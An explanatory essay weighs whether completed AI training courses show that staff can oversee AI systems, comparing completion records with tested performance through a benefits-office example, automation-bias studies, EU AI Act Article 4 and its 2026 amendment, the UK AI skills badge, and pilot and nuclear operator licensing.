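# Whether completed AI training courses show that staff can oversee AI systems

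## What a completion record shows and what AI oversight requires

AI oversight means watching an AI system's outputs or actions, noticing when they are wrong or harmful, and correcting, stopping or escalating them. Organisations that use AI in their decisions usually give this work to existing staff, and many train them with an online course. The learning management system that delivers the course logs a completion record for each person who reaches the end, whether or not the course includes a quiz. Some people treat this record as reasonable evidence that staff can oversee the system, while others accept only a demonstration in which staff find actual mistakes. A third group thinks that workload, authority and job design matter more than any training.

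Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to score every claim from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that fraud or a mistake is more likely. Caseworkers then decide whether to pay, ask for more papers or open an investigation. An auditor finds a claim that was wrongly scored 91 because the system merged the claimant's earnings with those of another man with the same name. The payslips in the file show the correct earnings. When the auditor asks whether the caseworkers could catch an error like this, the head of the office answers that 98% of them have completed a course on the responsible use of AI.

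### The steps of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, the benefits office has effective oversight if fewer people wrongly lose money, whatever courses the staff have attended. Oversight does not arise by accident, so the framework also requires somebody to name the overseers, train them and fit them into the organisation.

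In the framework, overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring includes having the right information, noticing the relevant cue and interpreting it correctly. For the benefits file, we can regroup these activities into four steps: monitoring, detecting, judging, and intervening or escalating.

Monitoring starts when the caseworker opens the claim. If the screen shows only the score of 91, even a skilled caseworker cannot see the merged earnings. If it also shows the earnings figure behind the score, the caseworker still has to notice that the figure disagrees with the payslips, and may miss this because of a cluttered interface, a lapse of attention or a shortage of time. The caseworker then has to judge whether the likely cause is a second job, a late payslip or a merged record, and how much harm would follow from acting on the score. Finally,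 the caseworker sets the score aside and pays the claim. Because the same fault may affect other files, somebody should also tell the technicians who watch the whole system and can retrain it or switch it off.

The table applies the requirements that Gaube and colleagues describe to this one file. The entries are illustrations.

| Step | Knowledge | Skill | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
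| Monitor | What the score rests on and how the system is known to fail | Reading the score alongside the evidence | Enough to open the supporting papers | Access to the data behind the score |
| Detect | What an ordinary file looks like | Spotting that payslips and recorded earnings disagree | Enough for the mismatch to register | Permission to look beyond the recommended action |
| Judge | The benefit rules and the standard for a faulty output | Weighing rival explanations and their consequences | Enough to check with an employer | Discretion to depart from the score |
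| Intervene or escalate | Which actions exist and whom to tell | Making the correction and writing a usable report | Enough to do both without missing a target | The right to override, and a channel to people who can suspend the system |

An online course can teach staff most of the knowledge they need to oversee an AI system and, if it includes practice, some of the skill. Caseworkers also need enough time to review each file and the authority to overrule the system's score, which a course cannot provide.

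In a hiring example from the same paper, the overseer is a hiring manager who has learned to assess applicants and to interpret the AI system's suitability score. The manager has a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors, and is allowed to ignore the score altogether. Gaube and colleagues still list the number of applicants and the limited time as reasons why a faulty evaluation might go unnoticed. Documenting the roles also revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. The example is constructed, so it shows how oversight by trained people could fail but not how often it does.

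How much skill an overseer needs depends on what the office wants the overseer to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails (handover), identifying faulty outputs (error detection), and relying on the system when, and only when, its output is right (synergy). Synergy rules out both accepting wrong outputs (over-reliance) and rejecting right ones (under-reliance). A caseworker who threw out every score would catch the merged record but also discard every useful warning. A fair test of an overseer therefore counts both the wrong outputs the person flags and the right ones flagged by mistake.

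### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to give it more weight than it deserves, which is known as automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In hiring, this would mean relying on a candidate's score instead of reading the file.

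Two kinds of error follow. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the caseworker sees 91 and opens an investigation even though the payslips contradict the score. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caseworker lets through another claim that scores 6, missing an obvious underpayment they would have spotted in a paper file.

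*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, measured in the laboratory how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights in which they tracked a target, followed a map and watched gauges. Some had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

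The result is relevant to training because the students followed the bad instructions even though they knew the aid could fail. The experimenters had told them this, and had also told them that their other instruments were always accurate. The students even thought the aid was worse than it was, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So they already knew the main fact conveyed by awareness training, which tells people about risks and principles without making them practise the task.

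The experiment showed that a warning was not enough, but it could not show whether the warning helped. Every student with the aid received it, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. The participants were students doing several tasks at once, and no real aircraft were at risk. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

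Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than participants who had no software.

Newer AI tools have not removed the problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. If staff at the benefits office can accept a score with one click but must write a justification to override it, the extra effort gives them a reason to accept bad scores.

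### Where completion sits among measures of training

Specialists in workplace training have long separated attendance from performance. Their most familiar scheme comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, who published it in 1959, and Peck, in *The Kirkpatrick Model*, cites a 2025 survey of 222 respondents in which 71% of organisations used it. (Peck sells a training tool himself.) The current definitions come from the family firm. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2022), in *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model*, describe four levels:

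1. **Reaction** is the degree to which participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant to their jobs. The benefits office would learn this from a feedback form.
2. **Learning** is the degree to which they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. A quiz covers some of this, and an exercise with faulty scores covers more.
3. **Behaviour** is the degree to which they apply the training back on the job. Here the office would have to look at how caseworkers handle real files.
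4. **Results** are the outcomes that the organisation wanted, such as fewer wrongful investigations.

Completion is not on the list. A caseworker can finish the course without liking it, learning from it or changing anything because of it, so a completion record does not establish even the first level. Two other models do include attendance, and both put it at the lowest level. Mississippi State University Extension's *Elevating Extension Educational Program Impact* describes an eight-level model that Thalheimer published in 2018. It starts with attendance, activity and learners' perceptions, followed by knowledge, decision-making competence and task competence. The other model, by the health educator Don Moore, has seven levels. According to *Completion to Capability*, a guide by the training vendor Ausmed, completion rates belong to the lowest of these, participation, which is one level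 below satisfaction, and they do not show the activity's value or its effect on learners.

Kirkpatrick's second level includes both knowledge and skill, and the difference matters a great deal for oversight. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick summarize knowledge as "I know it" and skill as "I can do it right now". A caseworker who can explain automation bias has knowledge, but finding the merged earnings record takes skill. Confidence is separate from both, because it concerns what people think they will be able to do. A survey in which staff rate themselves ready to oversee AI measures only their confidence.

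Few organisations evaluate training at the higher levels of the scale. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick cite figures from 2009 in which organisations measured reaction in some form for about 78% of training events, behaviour 25% of the time and results 15% of the time. Peck cites a 2016 survey in which 35% of organisations evaluated results. These figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend, but both sources suggest that the benefits office would not be unusual if it had never checked what its caseworkers do with a wrong score.

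### From a record to a conclusion

A completion record may be accurate and still be poor support for a particular claim. Researchers who study testing use the word validity for the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test or record. Samuel Messick, a psychologist whose work shaped the modern usage, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The same holds for an entry in the learning management system. The entry is excellent evidence that a caseworker reached the last slide on 3 March. It is also decent evidence that the office offered the training, which is useful to an organisation that has to show what it did about the EU AI Act's provisions on staff AI literacy. Showing that the caseworker would catch the 91 would take a good deal of other evidence.

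Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, proposed a way of finding out how much. He treats the interpretation of a score as an argument made of several inferences, running from what a person did on one occasion to what the person would do elsewhere and then to a decision. Each inference needs support of its own. For the benefits office the argument runs:

finished the course → learned it → can do it → does it at work → still does it under pressure

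A completion record doesn't show that someone learned the material if they could have clicked through the slides while answering email. A passed quiz is some evidence of learning, depending on how hard the quiz is to pass without having learned anything.

Staff who know that an AI system can be wrong may still fail to correct its errors. Skitka's students had learned that the aid was fallible, but most of them could not use that knowledge to respond correctly while they were busy with other tasks. The auditor needs to know whether staff are competent, meaning that they can do a stated task to a stated standard under the conditions in which it is done. An exercise with faulty risk scores would give much more direct evidence of this than a question about the definition of automation bias.

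Trainers call the third step transfer, which means applying training on the job. Even a realistic exercise does not show that it has happened. Peck argues that scores from a simulated conversation are evidence of learning, not behaviour, because the practice still takes place inside a learning experience. The same reasoning applies to a simulated case file. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick add that employers often blame poor performance on a lack of knowledge or skill, when low motivation or something in the workplace is the more common cause. Citing a 2006 book by Brinkerhoff, they say that as much as 85% of people apply their training where employers reinforce it with support and accountability, against about 15% where employers rely on the training event alone. These figures deserve caution because their firm sells training evaluation and its introduction does not describe the studies behind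 them. The direction of the claim is still plausible, which gives the office a reason to look at real files.

Kirkpatrick's scheme has no separate level for the last arrow, although much can go wrong there. A caseworker may check payslips carefully in a quiet week and stop checking when the backlog doubles. Gaube and colleagues mention that organisations undermine their own overseers when, for example, productivity targets reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Observing the office only in the quiet week would provide good evidence for the third arrow but none for the last.

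Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that four out of five people who complete one step also complete the next. Of 100 caseworkers who finish the course, 80 would learn the material, 64 would be able to do the task, 51 would do it at work and about 41 would still do it under pressure. A missing completion record also does not prove that a person is unable to do the work, because an experienced caseworker may have been catching bad scores for years before the course existed.

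### A worked example with invented numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a completion record supports the claim that a staff member can oversee AI systems. It is the probability of the person having the record if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the record does not change how likely the claim is, and the higher the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the record supports the claim.

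Every figure that follows is invented. A large office has 1,000 caseworkers. Call a caseworker able if he or she would catch wrong risk scores, to the standard the office has set, in the ordinary conditions of the job. Suppose that 400 are able and 600 are not. Before looking at any record, then, the chance that a given caseworker is able is 40%. The course is compulsory and nearly everyone finishes it: 98% of the able and 95% of the unable. The likelihood ratio of a completion record is

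0.98 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.03

To update the 40%, the auditor converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. Odds of 40 to 60 are about 0.667. Multiplying by 1.03 gives about 0.69, which is a probability of about 41%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about this caseworker.

Suppose the office tests caseworkers by having them review files, some of which have wrong scores. Suppose also that 85% of those who can oversee the system pass, as do 20% of those who can't, through luck or because the test is imperfect. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.85 ÷ 0.20, or 4.25, and a pass raises the probability that a caseworker can oversee the system from 40% to about 74%. In a group of 100 caseworkers, 34 of the 40 who can oversee the system would pass, and so would 12 of the 60 who can't, so 34 of the 46 who pass can oversee it.

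| Evidence about a caseworker | Able (of 400) | Not able (of 600) | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the course | 392 | 570 | 41% |
| Did not finish | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| Passed the test | 340 | 120 | 74% |
| Failed the test | 60 | 480 | 11% |

A missing completion record is more informative than a present one because it lowers the chance that a person can do the job from 40% to 21%, but only 38 people in 1,000 lack a record. Passing the test is also far from a guarantee. If an office put all 460 people who pass in charge of risk scores, 120 of them would be unable to do the job.

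Adding a quiz to the course doesn't automatically produce a test of this quality either. If staff can retake an easy quiz until they pass, perhaps 95% of those who can oversee AI systems and 80% of those who can't will pass. The ratio of these pass rates is about 1.19, and the chance that someone who passed can oversee AI systems is only 44%.

When completion is this high, the result hardly depends on the choice of 98% and 95%, even if able caseworkers in a real office are much keener to finish. In the first benefits office, 98% of all caseworkers finished. Suppose again that 40% are able. The share of able people among those who finished is highest if every able caseworker finished, at 40 ÷ 98, or 40.8%. It is lowest if the missing 2% were all able, at 38 ÷ 98, or 38.8%. With a completion rate of 60%, the share could be as high as 67%, because many more of the unable could be among those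 who didn't finish. The closer the completion rate gets to 100%, the less the auditor can learn about any one caseworker from that caseworker's record.

The 40% is the share of able caseworkers after the course, and the calculation does not show whether the course raised that share, perhaps from 20%, or left it unchanged. If the office had solid evidence that this course turns most people into capable reviewers, it could start from a much higher figure, and a long list of completions would then show how many people had received effective training. That evidence has to come from studying the course, for example by comparing caseworkers who have taken it with similar caseworkers who have not, on files where the right answer is known.

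## The case for accepting completion records

The head of the benefits office could instead have told the auditor that the office had a duty to train its caseworkers and did so, and that the completion records show who finished and when. The head could have added that nobody promised every caseworker would notice when a score of 91 was based on another man's earnings. On this view, the low likelihood ratio in the worked example doesn't weaken the office's case, because the office offers the record only as proof that it provided the training.

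Compliance officers like completion records because they settle questions of fact with little work. The learning management system adds an entry whenever somebody finishes a course, so a thousand entries take hardly more work than one. Every entry has the same form, and an auditor can check 20 names against the payroll in an afternoon. Testing ability takes far more work, because somebody has to write case files with known faults, decide what counts as catching one, and write new files once staff have shared the old ones. Two assessors might also disagree about how to mark a caseworker who noticed the wrong earnings but opened an investigation anyway, even though they would agree on whether she had finished the course.

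Staff have their own reasons to prefer completion records. In the worked example, 60 of the 400 caseworkers who were able to do the job failed the test. If the office stopped everyone who failed from working with the risk scores, those 60 would lose work they could do because of a test whose accuracy nobody had checked. A completion requirement treats everyone alike, and almost anyone can meet it.

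A rule that required proof of ability could also reward the wrong employers. An office that set an easy quiz could report a 95% pass rate, while an office that tested its caseworkers honestly and found that half of them missed planted mistakes would have created evidence against itself. If the law requires only training, employers have less to fear from honest testing.

The simplest argument is that small employers cannot afford anything more. Marc Clemens, who runs a platform for freelancers, points out in *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026) that the law does not require a one-person business to obtain a certificate or take a course. A freelancer who drafts client proposals with a chatbot is a deployer under the EU AI Act, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Clemens recommends that freelancers take thirty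 minutes to write a one-page note on which tools they use, what can go wrong and what they do about it. They should also keep a dated list of what they have read, watched or tried, and he considers half a page a year enough. There is no obvious person to examine the competence of a one-person business, or to pay for the examination.

These arguments rest on a legal distinction between a duty to make a proper effort and a duty to reach a result. A surgeon has a duty to operate carefully but no duty to cure the patient. Similarly, an employer can choose a suitable course and pay staff for their time on it, but it cannot control what each of them remembers.

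### How Article 4 changed

European legislators have largely adopted this reasoning. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the EU as the first jurisdiction with an economy-wide AI literacy duty. The duty is in Article 4 of the AI Act. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

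Article 4 first applied on 2 February 2025. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, quotes its wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others who operated AI systems for them had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The first phrase concerns effort and the second concerns the result, which makes them hard to reconcile. The Act did not explain how to recognise a sufficient level, so an employer could work hard at training and still not know whether it had complied.

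To remove the problem, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*). The package would have replaced the mandatory duty in Article 4 (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). The Commission and the member states would instead have encouraged employers to train their staff. An employer that did nothing would have broken no rule, and completion records would have had no legal purpose under Article 4.

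The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, takes a middle course. Deployers and providers still have a duty to act, but only to "support the development" of AI literacy among the same people. They must consider what those people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. Under a new sentence, employers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and they took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

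Legislators explain the change in recital 8 of the amending regulation. Stakeholders had told them that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of provider and deployer. Data also indicated that such obligations add to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions. The concerns about suitability and compliance burden justify a lighter duty, but they don't support the idea that people who have taken a course can oversee an AI system, and the recital cites no evidence that they can.

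Clemens repeats a popular summary of the reform, that it turned a duty of results into a duty of means. This slightly exaggerates the change, since the old wording already required only an employer's best effort. The reform removed the standard of sufficient literacy that this effort was meant to achieve. Previously, an authority could have told the benefits office that its caseworkers' literacy was insufficient, and the office would have had to argue about their actual level. Now they would argue about the measures the office had taken. The reform kept the stricter rules on human oversight of high-risk systems in Articles 14 and 26(2).

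### What the authorities accept as proof

The European Commission had accepted modest records before the amendment. Its questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, published in May 2025, told employers that they did not need a certificate and could keep an internal record of training and other guidance. They also did not have to measure what employees knew. Article 4 then required a sufficient level of AI literacy, so the Commission was telling employers to aim for a level they did not have to check. The 2026 amendment brought the law closer to the guidance.

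According to Clemens, the Commission updated its answers on 27 July 2026 and kept its answer about certificates. OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, a Spanish news article on the amended rules, likewise reports that internal records are acceptable and that employers need neither a particular course nor an AI officer.

In its guidance, however, the Commission has always expected more than a list of names. It wants employers to work out which AI systems they use, what can go wrong with them and what their staff already know, and to base the training on that. Employees who write advertisements with ChatGPT should know that its output can contain made-up information. A person who reviews a system's outputs needs skills suited to that system. The Commission also warned that asking staff only to read the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient" in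 many cases. It keeps a public collection of training practices from other organisations, but an employer that copies one is not presumed to have complied.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar view of the amended article. In *AI literacy*, it says employers need no standardised course, outside certification or advance check by the authorities. It still recommends good records, because these let an employer prove at any time that it has met Article 4. A good record covers the type of training, its content and length, and who took part, so completion dates alone are not enough to follow this advice. The regulator also advises employers to evaluate regularly whether the training met its objectives, and to offer refresher courses when systems or uses change.

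Law firms are giving clients much the same advice. Lewis Silkin (2026) writes that, in practice, employers should document training and awareness programmes but need not certify individual competence.

Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will judge these records. National market surveillance authorities, which police most AI systems, have been able to enforce Article 4 since the start of August 2026. The EU's AI Office handles the large general-purpose models, as Help Net Security explains in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They went to model developers and concerned safety, security, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. No penalty against an employer over staff literacy was publicly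 known by early October 2026. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, also has to adopt recommendations with common objectives for AI literacy, and these could give authorities a firmer standard for judging records.

According to the Commission's answers, any sanction must be proportionate and is more likely where there is proof that an incident came from a lack of appropriate training or guidance. An authority might therefore ask for the benefits office's training records only after a claimant has wrongly lost money. By then, who finished the course will matter less than whether it covered the kind of mistake that occurred.

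### The British badge

The United Kingdom relies on free courses and a badge that workers can show to employers. In June 2025 the government set out to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized firms. The UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* describes courses, some of which take under 20 minutes, that workers complete to earn a virtual "AI foundations" badge. At the launch, techUK, a participating trade association, counted 14 courses.

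Skills England, the government's skills agency, checked the courses against its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), which covers six skills: writing clear instructions for AI tools, using them in routine tasks, using simple automation software, adjusting a tool's settings, understanding the risks of AI, and analysing information with AI. The last skill includes checking outputs for accuracy and spotting errors, which is close to the detecting step of AI oversight, at least for simple tools.

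Smith (2026), who chairs Skills England, says in *AI Skills Boost* that the badge confirms that holders "have learned all the AI foundation skills" and that they can put it on their CVs. The agency goes further and says that the courses and badges help employers to know that workers can use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly. An OECD analyst's entry on the programme, *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), calls the badge "portable evidence of skills" and assurance for employers. These claims move along the chain from the first section, from "finished the course" to "learned it" and then to "can do it".

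Skills England assessed the courses, and the programme gives the badge to anyone who completes one. A good syllabus makes it more likely that people learn something, but an employer cannot tell from a CV whether the applicant did. The shortest courses also leave little time for practice, since covering six skills in 20 minutes allows a little over three minutes for each.

The badge covers simple tools. If somebody uses a chatbot to draft reminders, an employer can reasonably accept weak evidence of skill, because a colleague will notice a bad reminder and it will do little harm. The badge is also voluntary, so it could distinguish between workers better than a compulsory course that 98% of staff finish. Workers who take a course in their own time may be more careful or more curious about AI than those who don't. A hiring manager could use that difference even if the course taught those workers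 nothing, but it would be a poor reason to put a badge-holder in charge of benefit risk scores.

The programme's totals are limited as evidence in the same way. The government announced in January 2026 that it had delivered one million courses since June, a figure based on calculations by 11 industry partners. It counts courses, so one person could be counted several times. Skills England published its benchmark on the day of the announcement, so the million courses predate the badge. By June 2026, a UK government research briefing had reported that available training did not consistently include or recognise skills such as validation and judgement. Caseworkers need those skills when a score looks wrong.

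### Evidence of diligence and evidence of ability

A completion record can be used as evidence of diligence, meaning that the organisation did what it should have done to prepare its staff, or as evidence of ability, meaning that a particular person can do the task. The worked example showed that the benefits office's 98% is weak evidence of ability, but it may still be good evidence of diligence.

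Completion alone does not establish diligence either. Suppose 98% of caseworkers finished a course at each of two benefits offices. The first office bought a short general introduction to chatbots and has not looked at it since. The second wrote a module on its own risk scores, used past mistakes as examples, gave caseworkers two paid hours for it and revised it when the system changed. Only the second office can easily show that it considered the context and the people affected, as Article 4 requires. An inspector would need the course content and the reasons for choosing it to tell the offices apart.

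Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of proof. For general awareness across the organisation, they would accept a training record or something equivalent. For people whose jobs require them to use AI, they want training records for the specific system and a written explanation of how the training fits the person's role and its risks. They would ask for a documented assessment of competence only from people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. So although they favour measurement, they still think a completion record is enough for most of the workforce.

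They also give the best practical argument against immediately requiring more than completion records. They say that most validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public, and that certificates issued now would make untested courses look rigorous. An employer required to prove staff ability now would have few good tests to choose from.

Velasco and colleagues' other main finding is less favourable to completion records. They say no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 calls for. Their brief addresses the older, stricter wording, and a programme can more easily "support the development" of literacy than ensure a sufficient level of it. The lack of evidence still weakens an employer's defence that it did its best. Choosing an untested course is reasonable when every course is untested, but less so once the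 office's own audit has found trained caseworkers approving obviously wrong scores. If the office then assigns the same course again, it will have another full set of completion records but a weaker case that it acted diligently.

The reliability of records also depends on who keeps them. Clemens advises freelancers to start their list with what they have already done this year and to "back-date honestly". Records in a learning management system are harder to falsify than a freelancer's own notes, although staff can still cheat on a course quiz.

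### Who needs which claim

A regulator enforcing Article 4 has to decide whether the benefits office took suitable measures, so it mainly needs evidence of diligence. Completion records are a sensible place to start, provided the office can also produce the course and explain why it fits the job. If the risk score counts as a high-risk system, the office will face more demanding questions about the people who oversee it once the postponed rules begin to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 December 2027.

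The evidence a court needs depends on the case. A claimant might sue the office for failing to train its caseworkers properly. The Commission notes that people who suffer harm may be able to sue under national law, although the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur says that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Training records would help the office defend itself in such a case. If the dispute is instead about whether a caseworker really reviewed the claim before stopping the payments, the court needs to know what she did with that file, and her course history is hardly relevant.

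An insurer that made staff training a condition of cover would only have to check that staff had completed it, so completion records would be enough. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how many wrong decisions will get past staff and what they will cost. Two offices with the same completion rate could differ widely on both, so the insurer would also want error rates, past complaints or test results.

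The office's board is in a similar position, except that it has to consider both claims. It must know that the office is meeting its legal duties, and a short report on training may be enough for that. It also decides whether to keep using the risk score, and on what terms. A board that sees "98% trained" on a slide about risk could easily mistake it for evidence of ability and approve a system whose mistakes nobody is catching. It would be safer for the office to report the completion rate under legal compliance and, under risk, either report what caseworkers do with wrong scores or admit that it does not know.

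The public can fairly use completion figures to judge whether a government is delivering the training it promised, as long as the figures count people as well as courses. Benefit claimants need to know whether reviewers would notice the evidence in their files. When the office tells the man whose claim scored 91 that trained staff review every decision, he will probably assume that somebody would notice his payslips. Before reassuring him, the office should have evidence that staff would notice them.

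## The case for requiring demonstrated performance

The most direct way to get that evidence is to give caseworkers some files with wrong scores and see what they do. People who hold the second view would require anyone who supervises a consequential AI system to show that they can do it before the organisation relies on them, and again at intervals. A course may help them prepare, but it can't replace the demonstration.

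The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) supports both testing staff and repeating the test. It calls for rules that require "a demonstrated ability to override the system" and not just the presence of a reviewer. The test needs repeating because people keep a skill by practising it, and AI now does most of the work that gave staff practice. For example, a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may stop noticing what a contract has left out. The article therefore recommends that staff regularly do some of their work without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. It has no measurements of how fast reviewers lose their skills. The case for a first test doesn't depend on skill loss, because a caseworker hired last month may never have had the skill.

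### Miller's pyramid

Medical educators have argued about this for decades. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, objected that medical schools tested what students knew and paid too little attention to how they would behave in a real consultation. He proposed a pyramid with four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. The table lists the tests that Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, match to each level, and adds a version for the benefits office.

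| Level | How medical schools test it | A version for caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Written exams and ordinary multiple-choice questions | Pick the right definition of automation bias |
| Knows how | Essays, problem-solving exercises and longer multiple-choice questions | Explain what to check when a score and the payslips disagree |
| Shows how | Simulated patients and clinical exams | Work through practice files without knowing which scores are wrong |
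| Does | Direct observation in real clinics | Handle real claims on an ordinary day |

Most quizzes at the end of online courses belong on the bottom level. A better quiz, with a description of a claim and a question about what the caseworker should do next, reaches the second. But the question still reveals that there is something to notice, and noticing it was the hard part of handling the claim that scored 91.

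Examiners can learn something about practical skill from written exams. *Factors predicting students' performance in the final pediatrics OSCE* followed three years of medical students who took an OSCE, an exam in which students move between timed stations and examiners mark them against a checklist. The correlation between the final written exam and the final OSCE was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between an earlier OSCE and the final one was only slightly higher, at 0.508, and in one of the three years the written exam was the better predictor. A practical test is therefore not always far more informative than a written one. But these were demanding exams that students could fail, so the result gives little support for relying on a quiz that staff can retake until they pass.

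Practical tests can also give high marks for poor reasoning. Witheridge and colleagues point out that a checklist records what a student asks and concludes, but not the reasoning. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year students whose OSCE scores did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning, though they warn that such studies are small and come from single institutions. At the benefits office, a caseworker who distrusts every high score would flag the merged record and get full marks. Witheridge and colleagues suggest having students explain their thinking aloud, and an assessor could ask caseworkers to do the same.

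The top level, "does", is the hardest to reach. Norcini (2003) stresses in *Work based assessment* that it refers to what happens in practice, not in an artificial test. *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning*, a review of digital courses for health and social care students, found 42 studies that measured the third level and none that measured the fourth. This gap matters because people can prepare for a simulation. *Teaching Medical Procedural Skills for Performance* describes how learners who concentrate on a fixed set of assessed cases may struggle to apply the skill to different ones.

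Some medical educators would add a fifth level, "trusted". *Entrustment Decision Making* defends the addition, arguing that before letting somebody work unsupervised, a supervisor has to do more than watch them do the task well. The supervisor also has to judge whether they could cope with something unexpected, and accept the risk that they can't. An office makes the same judgement when it puts a caseworker in charge of risk scores, because next year's faults may be very different from the ones in the test.

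### Airline pilots

US airlines must regularly train and check their pilots to ensure that each one is competent to operate the specific aircraft. Check pilots, who conduct these checks, must be approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and have demonstrated their own ability, according to the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024).

A federal rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, requires captains to have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months in the type of aircraft they will fly. Within the past six months, they must also have either passed another check or completed an approved simulator course. So even airline regulators accept a completed course for part of what they require, but the course takes place in a simulator and can't replace the yearly check.

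During the check, the pilot performs set manoeuvres, including some with simulated failures such as losing an engine on take-off. A pilot who gets one wrong may receive extra training on the spot and try again. If the pilot's performance is still unsatisfactory, the airline can't use them until they pass a check.

A rule for smaller commercial operators comes closer to AI oversight. Some of them may let a pilot fly with an autopilot in place of a co-pilot. Under US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, the pilot must show that they can fly competently on instruments both with and without the autopilot, and must repeat the autopilot check every 12 months. The equivalent for a caseworker would be to assess some claims with the risk score on the screen and others without it, because an assessor who only saw her work with the score could not tell whether the judgement was hers.

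Airlines in Britain and the EU can use a newer approach, evidence-based training. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training* calls for at least six modules over three years. Each module starts with a flight scenario in which an assessor looks at all the pilot's competencies and works out what training the pilot needs. EU rules add that the scenario must represent the conditions in which the airline flies. The pilot then trains on particular manoeuvres, followed by further scenarios.

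An office could also put the assessment first, at almost no cost, by testing staff before a refresher course rather than straight after it. The results would then show what staff could have done at work the previous week, rather than what they remember on the afternoon of the course.

### Nuclear reactor operators

The people who run US nuclear power plants need individual licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Applicants must pass a written examination and an operating test. Under the rules in the eCFR, both must follow criteria that the NRC publishes, and a plant that prepares its own examination and test needs the NRC's approval. Applicants who fail can reapply with a statement of their additional training. Under the 2011 edition of the rules, printed by the GPO, an applicant who passed only one part could ask not to repeat it.

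The licence covers a single plant, and only the controls that it names. It lasts six years at most, and during that time the operator goes through one requalification programme after another, none longer than two years. The eCFR describes what this involves:

- Operators attend lectures and practise on the controls or on a simulator. They rehearse some events every year, including a loss of coolant, and others every two years.
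- They take a comprehensive written examination and, every year, an operating test in which they have to carry out the actions and show that they understand them.
- Supervisors or training staff observe and evaluate them, including during real or simulated emergencies.

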